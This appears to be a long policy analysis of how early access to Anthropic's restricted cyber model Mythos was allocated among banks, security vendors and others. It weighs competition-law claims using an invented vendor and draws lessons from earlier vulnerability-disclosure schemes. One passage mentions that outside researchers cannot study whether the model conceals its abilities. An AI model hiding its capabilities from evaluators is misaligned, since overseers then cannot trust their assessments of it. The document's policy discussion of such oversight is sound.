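Two weeks after the launch, Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, objected to the arrangement. His speech in Rome, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (Nagel, 2026), discussed how AI could affect growth, inflation and financial stability. *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Koranyi) quotes him warning that Mythos was a "double-edged sword" and concluding that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions". *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says* (The Star, 2026) reports that he did not want a select club of big American corporations to keep it to themselves.

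The distortion he feared could arise when one bank repairs its systems before a rival does. The first bank is less likely to suffer a theft or a long outage, and it can say so when it competes for a company's account. The rival is no worse at banking but has to explain why it hasn't run the same tests. The European Central Bank added to the pressure by giving banks until the end of October to plan their protection against AI-enabled attacks, according to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*. Many of those banks had spent most of the year without the best-known tool for the job.

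The hard part of Nagel's position is deciding who counts as "relevant". Germany alone has more than a thousand banks, and in April Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted for a wide release. Giving all of them a lightly restricted Mythos would have created a thousand places from which someone could steal access. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get in but that it was right to limit access for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. His view carries some weight because the limits didn't help his own bank.

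There are decent reasons to start with the largest banks. Their failure would hurt the most people, including customers of other banks that lend to them or clear payments through them. They also have the staff to act on the results. Bank of America had 3,000 people on this kind of work and added 1,000 contractors in the second quarter. In *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry*, Abrol thinks banks without access should worry less about when they will get it than about whether they will be ready to use it safely.

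Size is a less convincing test for early access when many firms share the same software. Revell (2026) complains in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations* that small American banks depend on a handful of companies for their core systems, which keep the accounts and process the transactions. Suppose one such company serves 1,000 banks with 15,000 customers each. A repair to its software would protect 15 million people, most of whom would gain nothing from a repair to JPMorganChase's private code. A lab that wanted to protect small banks would therefore start with their suppliers. Some of these suppliers may be among the 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June but did not name.

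In a letter of 8 June, Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, asked the heads of six American banks what standards they had to meet to qualify for access, beyond being systemically important, and how they were sharing their findings with other banks (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026). Her letter lists five of the six as having said they had Mythos. The exception is Wells Fargo, which is just as systemically important, so either systemic importance was not the only criterion or Wells Fargo had access and had not said so.

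### What early access was worth to a bank

Large banks told smaller ones about some of what they found, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), although Glasswing's non-disclosure agreement initially limited what partners could share. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies. Such warnings are useful mainly for products that several firms use.

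Early access also brought extra work and expense. Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of low- and moderate-severity flaws, some of which it could chain into a serious one, and banks had to patch in days what they used to leave for weeks. TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* reports that the bank spent "a couple hundred million plus", but that figure overstates the cost of patching because it also covers the bank's problems with money-laundering rules.

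Labour cost far more than the model did. Reading a billion tokens and writing 100 million would have cost $37,500 at the April price and $12,000 at the November price. A thousand contractors would cost $100 million a year, assuming a modest wage of $100,000 each. A bank that gets access later has to make the same repairs with a cheaper model, so the early bank mainly gains time. The extra time matters only if attackers get similar tools before the later bank finishes its repairs.

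The delay for British banks was also shorter than the Mythos dates suggest. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* reports that nine of them, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, got GPT-5.5-Cyber about eight weeks after the Glasswing launch, and that AISI had found that it performed similarly to Mythos. Anthropic replied that Mythos was more capable and needed more caution. If AISI is right, American banks had a lead of roughly two months over their British rivals, during which no attacker is known to have had a similar model. Nagel was right that there was a distortion, but it seems small on this evidence.

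The labs may have gained more business from the banks than the banks gained from each other. By November, the ten largest Fortune 500 banks were all Anthropic customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work*. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said the people developing the software are also trying to sell the bank their services. But Barclays is also a customer, and British banks had to wait for access, which counts against the idea that Anthropic simply served its best clients first.

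### Security vendors

Security vendors, which sell protection to other companies, can turn early access into revenue more directly than banks can. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are security vendors.

Early access can improve a vendor's product because the vendor learns how to instruct the model and which of its answers to trust. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against hackers, told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use Mythos before looking for bugs, and then had to build a methodology around the model. Rivals admitted later may start using Mythos 5.2 without that experience. But if a weekend was enough to get started, a competent rival could probably catch up within weeks of getting access.

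A vendor that finds a flaw early can also add protection against it to its own products before anyone else has heard of it, and later publish the discovery under its own name. Vendors can use their membership to sell products, too. Buyers find it hard to tell good security products from bad ones until something goes wrong, so a famous lab's endorsement may sway them more than it would in a market where products are easy to compare. Anthropic's own announcement publicized the eleven launch partners, while those admitted in June had to announce their own membership.

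Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, lawyers at the American firm Fenwick, argue in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a competitor's early access changes who wins if others cannot get it, while a delay that affects all companies equally does not. They advise clients to seek a place in a developer's early-access tier because it "can become an asset".

It is much harder to show that members have outperformed outsiders. CrowdStrike's account describes what it did, but not the results, and the company benefits from seeming to have special expertise. Anthropic's totals for flaws found have no comparison group. The fall in security firms' shares in March isn't evidence of an advantage either, because it came before anyone knew which firms would be members.

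Outsiders could also turn to OpenAI from mid-April and to Google by the autumn. A vendor that only Anthropic had turned away was therefore at most six months behind, and perhaps only a few weeks behind if OpenAI's model was good enough for its work. Anthropic now also requires members to get separate approval for work on customers' behalf.

### Who gets left out

Community banks are held back more by a shortage of staff than by a lack of access. Reuters' sources named the cost of Mythos and a lack of processing power as barriers, and Mike Krieger, one of Anthropic's leaders, said the company weighed both safety and business needs when it set prices. But running the model costs much less than fixing the flaws it finds, and a bank with two IT employees can't work through a thousand findings. Such banks rely on vendors, and in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni,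 2026), their executives said regulators should set standards for the added risk.

Rural hospitals are in the same position, with older equipment and even less money. The June executive order directed the US cyber agency to help both groups, among others. Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, have had a way to get access to the model from the start and mostly lack time.

Independent security researchers are also at a disadvantage. Many live on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, and normally only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A vendor with Mythos could find a flaw first. Individuals can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but not for Red Team Access. The labs can argue that a lone researcher is harder to vet and has no employer to supervise them. That is true, but a skilled individual with a twenty-year record still gets a weaker tool than a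 new employee of an approved firm.

AI safety researchers fit the access rules worst of all. Studying whether Mythos conceals its abilities is not network defense, and Glasswing chose participants for the importance of their software, so a research institute would not have qualified even with perfect security. A few official testers, such as AISI, get access by arrangement with the lab, but everyone else has to study the public model with its safeguards on. As a result, the labs' claims that justify restricting the model get less outside scrutiny. However, each extra copy of the unrestricted model is another that a thief could steal.

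Smaller and open-source AI developers also missed the private preview of the US framework for testing advanced models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Companies that have read the rules can build their procedures around them. Open-source interests had some representation, since Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, sent staff to the meetings. The disadvantage is also limited for now because the framework is voluntary and few small developers are close to building a model it would cover.

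### What competition law would say

Competition law targets agreements that restrict competition and certain abuses by companies with great market power, but it leaves most business advantages alone. For example, Osier, an invented vendor with 70 employees in Ghent, sells a tool that searches customers' code for flaws. It asked Anthropic for Mythos Preview in April and got no answer. In June, two banks moved their contracts from Osier to a Glasswing member that advertised its access. Osier also competes with Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security.

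For most of its possible claims, Osier must first show that Anthropic has market power. EU courts presume dominance when a company holds half of a market, and American courts usually require a much larger share to find a monopoly. Osier would define the market as models that can build exploits as well as Mythos, and say that Anthropic had nearly all of it in April. Anthropic would point to OpenAI, which was weeks behind, and to Google. Courts look for market power that lasts, so a lead of weeks is already a serious weakness in Osier's case.

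#### Refusal to deal

A company may normally choose its customers. The best-known American exception is the 1985 Aspen Skiing case, in which the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell its rival tickets even at full retail price. In the 2004 Trinko case, the Supreme Court described Aspen as close to the outer limit of the law. Osier never had Mythos, so Anthropic didn't end a profitable relationship with it, and a US antitrust claim would probably fail. The case of a foreign vendor that lost Mythos in June would be closer to Aspen, but the US government ordered that cut-off.

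The EU test is also hard to pass. In the Bronner case of 1998, an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said the refusal would be unlawful only if the service was indispensable, with no realistic substitute, and the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper. Osier could have applied for OpenAI's model a week after Glasswing began, so it may have had a substitute.

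Osier's best argument comes from a newer case. Google had refused to make an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that such a refusal could be illegal even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use. Anthropic also builds its models for other companies to use. But the Google case was about making two products work together, and Osier wants access to the model itself. The Court also allowed a refusal if opening the platform would endanger its security.

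#### Exclusive dealing

Exclusive dealing means a buyer or seller agrees not to trade with the other side's competitors. It becomes illegal when it shuts rivals out of a large part of the market, often 40 percent or more in American cases. Osier would need a clause that, for example, made CrowdStrike the only company allowed to use Mythos for a certain kind of product, and no such clause is publicly known. Several competing vendors were in Glasswing from the first day, and two launch partners, Google and Microsoft, sell AI models of their own. The non-disclosure agreement kept some findings from outsiders, but it didn't stop anyone from buying elsewhere. This is Osier's weakest claim unless an undisclosed contract turns up.

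#### Discrimination

EU law forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently if that puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. American law has no similar general rule, and its best-known statute on price discrimination covers goods, not services such as access to an AI model.

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Because a flaw in CrowdStrike's software can do enormous damage, Anthropic had a good reason to help the company check its own code first. But Osier and CrowdStrike are in nearly the same position when they use the model to search a customer's code, because their difference in size matters much less there. Osier should therefore complain only about that use.

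Osier would still have to show that the difference in treatment could distort competition. In a 2018 case about fees charged to a Portuguese television company, the Court of Justice said that unequal treatment alone is not enough and that courts must look at all the circumstances. Two lost contracts would help Osier's case, especially if the banks put their reasons in writing, but Osier would still have to prove dominance.

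#### How much a security reason counts

Courts have been suspicious of companies that use safety as a general excuse. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Hilti, which makes nail guns, argued that rivals' nails were dangerous, but in 1991 an EU court was not persuaded by this defence because public authorities already existed to deal with dangerous products. But in 2023, a US appeals court accepted Apple's security reasons for controlling which apps people can install on iPhones.

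Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos from the public in April would probably satisfy a court, because it was specific and AISI's tests supported it. Its reason for choosing among companies that all had a legitimate use is weaker, because it depends on how many applicants Anthropic could check at the time. Osier could point out that Anthropic had built a system for vetting small firms by October, and ask why it had none in April. Anthropic could answer that it had to invent the procedure in a hurry for a model nobody had handled before. A judge might well accept that answer for the spring, but would accept it much less readily a year later.

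Even a strong competition case would come too late to help Osier, because such cases commonly take years and by the time of a judgment everyone might have a better model than Mythos Preview. If officials had picked the members, Osier would have even less chance, since US antitrust law does not reach the federal government and EU law can excuse a company if a government gave it no choice. Most of what looks unfair about early access is therefore probably legal.

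### Telling security need from privilege

An advantage follows from security need if a firm gets it by protecting other people, and if another firm able to protect as many people would have been treated the same way. JPMorganChase gains from repairing its payment systems, but so do its depositors, and the bank's gain is a by-product of a sensible policy. The same applies to CrowdStrike's repairs to its own software. But the publicity of being a launch partner protects nobody, and neither does a British bank's delay in getting the model when an American competitor's London office already has it.

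Selling protection lies in between. A vendor that uses Mythos to scan 500 customers' code makes them safer, and it would be unreasonable to object just because the vendor earns money from it. But Osier's customers would also have been safer if Osier had been given access. If anything is unfair here, it is that a lab may have chosen which of two useful vendors could offer the service without applying the same test to both.

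The delays of 2026 offer a way to measure this, because some of them had nothing to do with how good the firms were. The 70 or so companies whose admission the White House held up resemble the members much more than a random group of outsiders would. Suppose the average member fixed 40 serious flaws in the months before it got Mythos and 100 in the same number of months afterwards, while the average delayed company went from 35 to 55. The effect of access would be

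$$(100 - 40) - (55 - 35) = 40$$

extra repairs per firm. The same sum for new contracts would give the commercial effect. If members fixed far more flaws but won no more business than the delayed companies, access mostly did what Anthropic said it was for. If they won contracts without fixing more, their advantage was mainly a badge. The delay lasted only about a month after it became public, so the British banks may provide a better comparison, with American lenders' London offices on one side and local rivals on the other for at least three months.

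Sales and repair figures would not be enough to determine why a lab chose one firm over another. Researchers would need the lab's own records of when each firm requested access, what score or reason the lab gave each request, and what happened to applicants who would have protected as many people but spent less on Claude.

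## How have earlier schemes for sharing security secrets chosen their members?

Long before AI labs had to choose early users, security experts had to decide who should hear about a software flaw before the public. They have argued about favouritism since at least 2001, and outsiders can study their schemes through the published rules, angry letters and leaks that resulted.

### Keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix

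Announcing a flaw before a patch exists would mostly help attackers, so the usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher who found the flaw privately tells the company that makes the software, the company writes a patch, and both publish on an agreed date. The period of secrecy is called an embargo.

Coordinators who share news of a security flaw choose people who can fix it, and being exposed to the flaw is normally not enough. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told US senators that disclosure between one researcher and one company is "largely a solved problem". Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled such cases since 1988. Disclosure is harder when many products share a flaw. Coordinators then usually tell the companies that made the faulty part first and the companies that build on it second. Only in rare cases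 do they also tell large service providers or the operators of critical infrastructure.

Coordinators keep the circle small because anyone in it could leak. Suppose each organisation has the same small chance $\lambda$ of leaking on any given day, independently of the others. If $N$ organisations keep a secret for $T$ days, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{NT}.$$

Suppose $\lambda$, the chance that any one organisation leaks a secret on a given day, is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure. If ten organisations must keep the secret for 180 days, the chance of a leak is 16 percent. With 50 organisations it is 59 percent, but shortening the embargo to 14 days reduces that to 7 percent. By shortening the embargo, a coordinator can therefore admit more members without raising the risk, and Manion advises shorter embargoes when many companies are involved.

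### Paying for early warnings

CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University and funded largely by the US government, collected reports of software flaws, passed them to software makers and published free advisories. In April 2001, it and a trade group launched the Internet Security Alliance. Members, including Nasdaq and the insurer AIG, got advance reports and access to CERT/CC's database. They paid $2,500 to $50,000 a year depending on their size, according to Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions*, though the money went to the alliance, not directly to CERT/CC. CERT/CC normally published a flaw after 45 days, so a member could in principle learn of it weeks before a similar company that had not paid.

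In a fact sheet reproduced in International Information Programs' *New Private-Sector Internet Security Alliance Launched* (2001), CERT/CC anticipated the objection that a publicly funded centre was favouring paying customers. It replied that it could not spend government money on new services for private companies, and that everything it already gave away would stay free. This is a decent reason for charging members, but it does not explain why payment should decide who gets information first.

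The alliance made members sign non-disclosure agreements and promised to drop any that broke them. Elias Levy moderated Bugtraq, the main public mailing list about security flaws. In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (Levy, 2001), he objected that a criminal with a business name, a P.O. box and a website could, at least in theory, join for $2,500.

The dispute became serious in early 2003. NGS Software, a British firm with 11 employees, learned from a software maker that government departments already knew about flaws NGS had reported. Its co-founder Mark Litchfield complained that CERT/CC was selling early access to other people's unpaid work, and he stopped sending it flaw reports, according to *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*. CERT/CC's manager, Jeffrey Carpenter, answered that the policy had been public for more than two years. He added that the government expected industry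 to share the cost because industry benefited too (Fisher, 2003, *NGS Software to Cease All Future Work With CERT*).

Carpenter was right that nobody had hidden the policy, but other researchers were also withholding information from CERT/CC. *CERT's 'favoritism' draws fire* (Lemos, 2003) reports that Internet Security Systems, a larger firm, said it would give CERT/CC only two days' notice before publishing. Chris Wysopal, a researcher at another firm, noticed that CERT/CC's advisories contained less new information than they had two years earlier. CERT/CC depended on researchers for its secrets, so they could punish what they saw as favouritism by sharing less.

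Leaks followed within weeks. In March, someone anonymously posted three unpublished advisories, all of which had gone to about 50 software makers (Fisher 2003, *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process*). After another leak in June, Carpenter said that CERT/CC still did not know which company was responsible (Fisher 2003, *CERT Seeks Source of Adobe PDF Flaw Leak*). The leaks show that a threat of expulsion is weak when the coordinator cannot find the culprit. They are not evidence against the paying members, because the leaked text came from messages to software makers.

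### The Linux distributors' list

A Linux distributor is a company or volunteer project that packages the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs into a complete operating system. Many distributors ship the same code, so one flaw can affect all of them. Openwall, a security project, hosts two private mailing lists where researchers can warn them all at once. One is only for Linux distributors, and the other also includes developers of similar operating systems.

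Getting in was once a matter of knowing whom to ask. An outside applicant, rf (2014), in *linux-distros membership*, asked publicly for somebody who knew the process to explain it. In 2017 the lists' administrator wrote down membership criteria and invited comments on them (Openwall, 2017). There are now nine, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. A distributor must, among other things:

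- have users outside its own organisation;
- have fixed security flaws for at least a year, within 10 days of their becoming public;
- do more than repackage another distributor's work, or justify why it needs early notice anyway;
- find somebody already on the private list, or an unaffiliated regular on the public one, to vouch for it;
- take on some of the work of running the lists.

Openwall explains the 10-day test by arguing that if a distributor takes a long time to fix a flaw, a few extra days of warning hardly help its users. The same argument applies to AI models. The rule about outside users excludes a company that runs a private version of Linux only for its own use, however rich or important it is, because its early fix would protect nobody else.

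Openwall allows an embargo of at most 14 days and prefers less than seven. Members may use a warning only to prepare a fix, or in rare cases to protect the servers their users most depend on. They may not tell their own customers about the flaw or even send them an unexplained patch. A member that leaks information must report the leak at once and investigate it. After the embargo, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it too.

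Applicants make their case on a public mailing list, so anyone can compare how the members treated similar distributors. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage, because they need a year's record and a sponsor. But the sponsor can come from the public list, so existing members cannot keep out a rival by refusing to vouch for it.

Enforcement has depended on a few people. When the administrator admitted Amazon's Linux team in 2014, he also had to remind members to keep to the deadline. He wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that he "never volunteered to be the (only) policeman". Three years later Amazon took on several administrative tasks, but it was listed only as the backup for the tedious work of watching public channels for leaks, which nobody had volunteered to lead.

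The rules also conflicted with the practice of the kernel's developers, who often publish a fix without saying that it concerns security. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public, and requires members to announce it then. After a debate in 2022, it allowed an exception for some kernel flaws. This gave the most important project on the list special treatment, but outsiders can read both the exception and the debate that led to it.

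### Microsoft's tiers

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells security companies beforehand about the flaws they fix, so their products can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the update.

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies whose governments require them to report flaws, and perhaps other newcomers |
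| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such legal duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on attacks |
| Validate | By invitation | A few trusted members that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft is inconsistent about where new members start. In one place it puts them all in the Entry tier, and in another it puts those without a reporting duty in Entry+. The difference matters to a small vendor because members in the ANS tier get 20 times as much notice as those in Entry.

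Members of Microsoft's scheme must sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and must build the protections themselves. They may not sell attack tools, which Microsoft defines to include penetration-testing tools. Ten days after each release, members report on how useful the information was, and after 30 days they list which flaws they protected customers against. A company that joins only for the status will struggle to complete the second report, and Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet these requirements.

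Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the membership criteria as "objective" and "measurable", but it also reserves Microsoft's right to decide on membership "in its sole discretion". Microsoft also sells security software, so some members are its competitors. If Microsoft refuses an applicant that meets every criterion, the applicant has no obvious way to find out whether competition was the reason.

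#### The limits on Chinese members

Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security firm, from MAPP for breaking its non-disclosure agreement, according to Microsoft's *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure*. In 2025, after investigating whether a leak had led to a wave of attacks on SharePoint, its software for sharing documents, Microsoft cut back early access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These would include China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that about a dozen Chinese companies were members at the time.

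They no longer get proof-of-concept code. Windows Central reported that they would get a general description at the same time as the patch, but under Microsoft's current rules they get six hours' notice.

An honest Chinese firm can fairly complain that it lost access because of where it is based. Its customers also run Windows, and they now get protection later. But the law may require even an honest firm to pass a secret to its government, so vetting the firm's own conduct would not remove the risk. Microsoft's rule is better than a list of banned countries in one respect, since its reason is explicit and it would apply to any country that adopted a similar law. Under the definition of favouritism used for the labs, which is based on misuse risk, the rule is harsh but probably not biased.

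### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, warned Intel, AMD and Arm about design weaknesses in their processors. The weaknesses, later named Meltdown and Spectre, could let a program read passwords and other secrets from memory it should not see. The danger was greatest on shared cloud servers, where strangers' programs run on the same chip. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but it extended this deadline to 9 January 2018.

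No written membership rule covered who was told early about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. Intel told computer makers and some cloud providers once the fixes were far enough along. Microsoft told several antivirus companies some weeks ahead, as Nellis (2018) reported in *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*. The flaws became public on 3 January, six days earlier than planned, after outsiders noticed that operating-system developers were preparing unusual patches.

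Amazon, Google and Microsoft knew about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws for months before they became public. DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr, which also rented out shared servers, found out only when the flaws became public. These six companies set up a joint chat channel to pool what they could learn, and a Packet executive said the company had been "playing catch up" (DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*).

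The US government heard just as late. None of the seven companies that answered a House committee's questions had warned CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's cyber-warning team, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Yet a few Chinese customers had been among the first to know, as the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) complained in letters to the companies. At a hearing that July, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that involving Huawei was "perhaps necessary" but that the company's ties to the Chinese government raised questions (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*).

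Intel (2018) defended its choices in a letter to the House committee. It makes components, so it needed computer makers to test and deliver the fixes, and it told only companies that could help. It knew of no attacks, and it had planned to brief governments before 9 January. Telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without producing the fixes any faster.

Ability to fix the flaw explains fairly well why a Chinese company that builds computers heard before the government, which could not repair a processor. It is a less convincing explanation for the treatment of small cloud companies, which had to patch their own servers and whose customers faced the same danger as Amazon's. Intel could argue that telling the largest providers protected the most people per secret shared, but that would mean choosing companies by size rather than by ability to fix the flaw.

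Manion called the handling "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had guarded the secret too tightly. CERT/CC would have told more organisations and accepted a higher risk of a leak. Some fixes also caused problems, partly for lack of time. One early Windows 7 update let any user take complete control of the computer, and others stopped some machines from starting.

Telling governments early raises a fairness problem, because a company that sells worldwide has to decide which governments to tell. Microsoft already had a programme that warned qualified governments five days before publication. For Meltdown and Spectre, that warning would have come on 4 January, a day after the leak.

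### Which rules limited favouritism

| | Internet Security Alliance | Linux distributors' lists | MAPP | Meltdown and Spectre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for members | Payment and a signed agreement | Ability to fix flaws quickly for others | Ability to protect Microsoft's customers | Usefulness to the companies making fixes |
| Longest notice | About 45 days | 14 days | 5 days in the tiers with a stated time | About 6 months |
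| Duty to contribute | Share data with CERT/CC | Do some of the lists' work | Two reports per release | Help to build or test fixes |
| Sanction for a leak | Expulsion | Must report and investigate it | Suspension or expulsion | Depended on private agreements |

Written criteria helped only when they tested whether a member would protect others. CERT/CC's policy was as public as Openwall's, but it admitted anyone who paid, and paying a fee shows little about that. Openwall's rules can also embarrass the people who enforce them, because each rule comes with a reason and applicants argue their case in public. Microsoft's criteria are nearly as specific, but meeting them doesn't guarantee admission because Microsoft keeps the discretion to refuse.

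The short deadline probably did the most to limit the harm from wrongly excluding someone. A distributor that Openwall's members wrongly turn away loses at most two weeks on each flaw. The small cloud companies lost months, and nobody had to justify that at the time. A deadline also limits the damage from mistakes that no one ever discovers, which membership criteria cannot do.

Rules requiring members to contribute gave administrators an impersonal reason to drop a member that was only collecting secrets. Removing members for leaks worked less consistently. Microsoft was able to remove DPTech because it could identify the company as the source of a leak, but removal failed at CERT/CC in 2003 because nobody could identify the source. Non-disclosure agreements protected the secrets but did not make the choice of members fairer.

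Openwall and Microsoft both publish the names of participants, although every member holds information that hackers would want to steal. Both accepted a risk similar to the one the AI labs reasonably worry about, that a full list would give attackers targets.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Early warning of a flaw stops being an advantage when the patch comes out, but a model keeps finding new flaws. Suppose a Linux distributor hears about two new flaws a week, and each stays secret for seven days. At any moment it knows about two flaws that an outsider does not, and that lead is no bigger after five years. Now suppose that exclusive use of a model lets a bank repair two extra flaws a week in its own private code. After 26 weeks it is 52 repairs ahead, and a rival bank that then gets the model will need time to catch up.

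AI labs would also find it harder to copy Openwall's deadline. Openwall can limit secrecy to 14 days because a patch makes the flaw harmless to everyone who installs it. No patch removes a model's ability to write exploits, so a lab could not safely open its strongest model to everyone after two weeks.

Adding an address to a mailing list takes almost no work, so Openwall has little reason to refuse a qualified distributor apart from the risk of a leak. An AI lab may also refuse applicants because it is short of computing capacity or staff, and outsiders can rarely check whether it is.

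Labs also have different financial incentives from Openwall and Microsoft. A lab gets paid each time a member uses its model, while Openwall gains nothing by admitting a rich member and Microsoft mainly gains safer customers. The Internet Security Alliance is the nearest precedent, but it sold advance knowledge of flaws that other people had found, whereas a lab sells its own product. Litchfield's complaint about unpaid work therefore does not apply to labs, but Levy's does, because a lab that chose users by their ability to pay would learn as little about them as the alliance did about its members.

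Unlike the organisers of any of these schemes, a lab can watch how a member uses the model and close the account within minutes. CERT/CC could not take back an email or see what its 50 recipients did with it. Expulsion should therefore work better for labs than it did in 2003, though it cannot recover an exploit that the member has already copied.

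## What rules would make early access fair?

In the older schemes, fairness could depend mainly on whether a member was able to fix flaws for other people. AI labs need further tests, because a cyber-capable model can give its early users a growing lead over their rivals, and some governments are asking for access too. People who call a list of early users unfair may mean any of four things.

Some people who call early access unfair mean that the lab did not give access where it would reduce harm the most, counting everyone the resulting repairs protect and subtracting the risk of misuse. Others mean that the lab gave similar applicants different answers. Others think the weakest defenders should come first, because an attack would hurt them most. Allied governments want parity, meaning the same models at the same time and on the same terms.

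A lab can avoid favouritism and still fail to meet other standards of fairness. If it admitted only the world's 50 largest software companies, for sound security reasons, it would be choosing on relevant grounds. But hospitals and most allied countries would not have the model.

### One place and two applicants

Suppose a lab has one early-access place left and two applicants. One is an American company whose software controls the pumps of 400 water utilities serving 20 million people. It employs 30 security engineers, and the lab has already admitted two of its rivals. The other is a Portuguese water utility with 500,000 customers and two people in IT, and nobody else in Portugal has the model.

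Admitting the pump company would reduce harm more than admitting the Portuguese utility. Even if half of the utilities never install the company's updates, the repairs would protect 10 million people, 20 times as many as the Portuguese utility serves. Equal treatment also favours the company, because the lab has already admitted two firms just like it. But the Portuguese utility is by far the weaker defender, and admitting it would bring Portugal closer to parity with its allies.

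The lab can ease the conflict if it can offer other help besides places. If the utility runs the pump company's software, the lab could admit the company on condition that it sends its software fixes to Portugal, and the lab could pay an engineer to install them. The utility might gain more from that than from an account its two employees have no time to use. Portugal's government would still have reason to complain, because an American company would decide when the software in the country's water supply gets fixed.

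Harm reduction should usually decide who gets access first, because it is the only good reason to restrict a model. But estimating it involves a lot of guesswork, and a lab could claim that almost any customer it favours would protect the most people. Equal treatment is a useful check on this. The claims of weak defenders and allies are easier to meet with money, staff and guaranteed minimum access than by reordering the whole list.

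### Did Anthropic's first choice reduce harm?

Anthropic's totals for Glasswing had no comparison group. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Relative to those firms, the members more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws.

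The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch. The share fell because members disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. This suggests that attackers did not use the extra disclosures, as some had feared, but it does not show that they carried out fewer attacks. The comparison could also be skewed because Anthropic picked the members and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules, though Mosk found similar results when he compared members with large non-Chinese firms for the weeks before the June expansion.

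After the launch, outside researchers who had searched only the members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Few of them gave up. This makes their exclusion look less damaging than it might have been, although Mosk measured their reports and not their incomes. Excluding Chinese firms also affects people outside China, because people in allied countries use Lenovo's computers, and a flaw that Lenovo misses puts them at risk.

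### Differential access

The most detailed method for choosing early users is older than Mythos. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points governments to a 2025 framework for "differential access" from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The framework sets out three approaches to deliberately giving defenders an advantage, rather than only keeping a dangerous tool from attackers.

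| Approach | Suitable models | Who gets them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk models, including those that open models already match | Nearly everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Early access and money for start-ups that build security tools for critical infrastructure |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk models | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Independent researchers may write exploits under monitoring |
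| Deny by Default | Models that could give a small criminal group the powers of a state | A few defenders | A government or lab runs the model and tests other organisations' systems for them |

Under the framework, a developer first rates the model's capability on AISI's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (a human expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The model's rating is its highest score in any area of hacking. Safeguards can lower the effective level, so one underlying model can suit two approaches. Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview was close to Deny by Default, and its present tiers are a form of Manage Access. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2 because its safeguards block most hacking work.

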